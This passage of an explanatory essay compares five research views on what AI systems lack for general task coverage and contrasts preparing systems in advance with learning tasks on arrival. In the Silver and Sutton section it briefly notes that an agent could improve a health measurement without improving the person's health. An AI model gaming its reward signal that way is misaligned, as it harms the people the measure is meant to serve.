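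### Five views of what is missing

Researchers who expect the current approach to succeed mostly want more data and more environments. They think a system fails at a task because its training included too few similar examples. Adding data and environments has the best record on published benchmarks. Its weakness is that someone has to identify each missing kind of task and find a way to score it.

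David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want systems to learn mainly from their own experience. Their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* describes agents that act over long periods and learn from measurable consequences, such as a user's health or a material's strength, instead of a person's opinion of each answer. These agents would need to explore and learn continually. They could go beyond human knowledge, which imitation can't do reliably. But health is a slow and noisy signal, and an agent could improve the measurement without improving the person's health.

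Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and later of Safe Superintelligence, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes excellent at it, but has a worse career than a student who practises for 100 hours and does well. If he is right, more training environments will mostly produce more specialists. General task coverage would then need a method that learns much more from each example, but he did not say publicly what that method is.

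Chollet proposes program search, in which a neural network suggests promising pieces and a search procedure assembles them into a new program for each task. Useful pieces go into a library for later tasks. Program search suits tasks such as sorting, which interpolation handles badly. It needs a way to test candidate programs, and their number grows quickly with length. If a program has ten places and each can hold any of 100 pieces, there are 10<sup>20</sup> possible programs. Language models that write and test code already do some of this, so the disagreement is partly about whether search needs a separate system.

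LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, proposes planning with a world model. The system would predict the consequences of possible actions in an abstract form, without generating every pixel or word, and choose the actions with the best predicted result. This could reduce the number of real trials a robot needs. But a planner searches for actions with good predicted results, including those whose predictions are wrong. The model therefore has to be accurate even for actions that are rare in its data, so exploration is still needed.

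These views overlap more than they appear to in public debate. An agent could use a world model to explore and program search to plan, then keep what it learned in its weights. The proposals differ most in what they treat as scarce: training tasks, experience, learning efficiency, good abstractions, or accurate predictions of what an action will do.

### Covering tasks in advance or learning them on arrival

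There are two strategies for general task coverage, and we should expect different results from them. The first is to prepare a system for every task before release. The second is to release a system that can learn a new task quickly when someone needs it. Broad data and environments mainly serve the first, while continual learning and better generalisation mainly serve the second.

| | Cover tasks in advance | Learn each task on arrival |
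|---|---|---|
| First try at an unfamiliar kind of task | Good only if training included something similar | Possibly poor |
| After practice with feedback | Little lasting change before the next model | Steady improvement that lasts |
| What limits coverage | The number of kinds of task developers can prepare | The time and feedback each task requires |
| Sign of progress | More kinds of task done at the first try | Fewer examples needed for each new kind |

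Researchers could test these predictions with a secret family of tasks. They would give a system 100 tasks in a row, with feedback after each, and compare its scores on the first ten and the last ten. A single average over all 100 would mix its initial ability with its ability to learn from feedback. The researchers would then start a new session without the earlier conversation to see whether any improvement lasted.

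Preparing a model for every task in advance is attractive where mistakes have serious consequences, as with a surgical robot that would otherwise learn on its first 50 patients. It also spreads the cost of building training environments, because one environment can help every user of the model. But rare tasks have few users to share that cost. For example, an unusual piece of factory equipment may exist in only one building.

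There, learning on arrival makes more sense. A worker could demonstrate the machine a few times and correct the system's mistakes. The system wouldn't need to know about that machine in advance, but it would need broad skills to understand the demonstration. In Qu's experiment, a system given 100 examples of the right kind before reinforcement learning solved nearly half the problems at the first try, while without them it learned nothing. Preparation can therefore determine what a system is able to learn later.

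Some tasks leave no time for either strategy. An engineer facing a new kind of power failure has no previous cases to study and may get only one chance to act. A system in that position would have to use skills it had learned on other problems to work out what to do.
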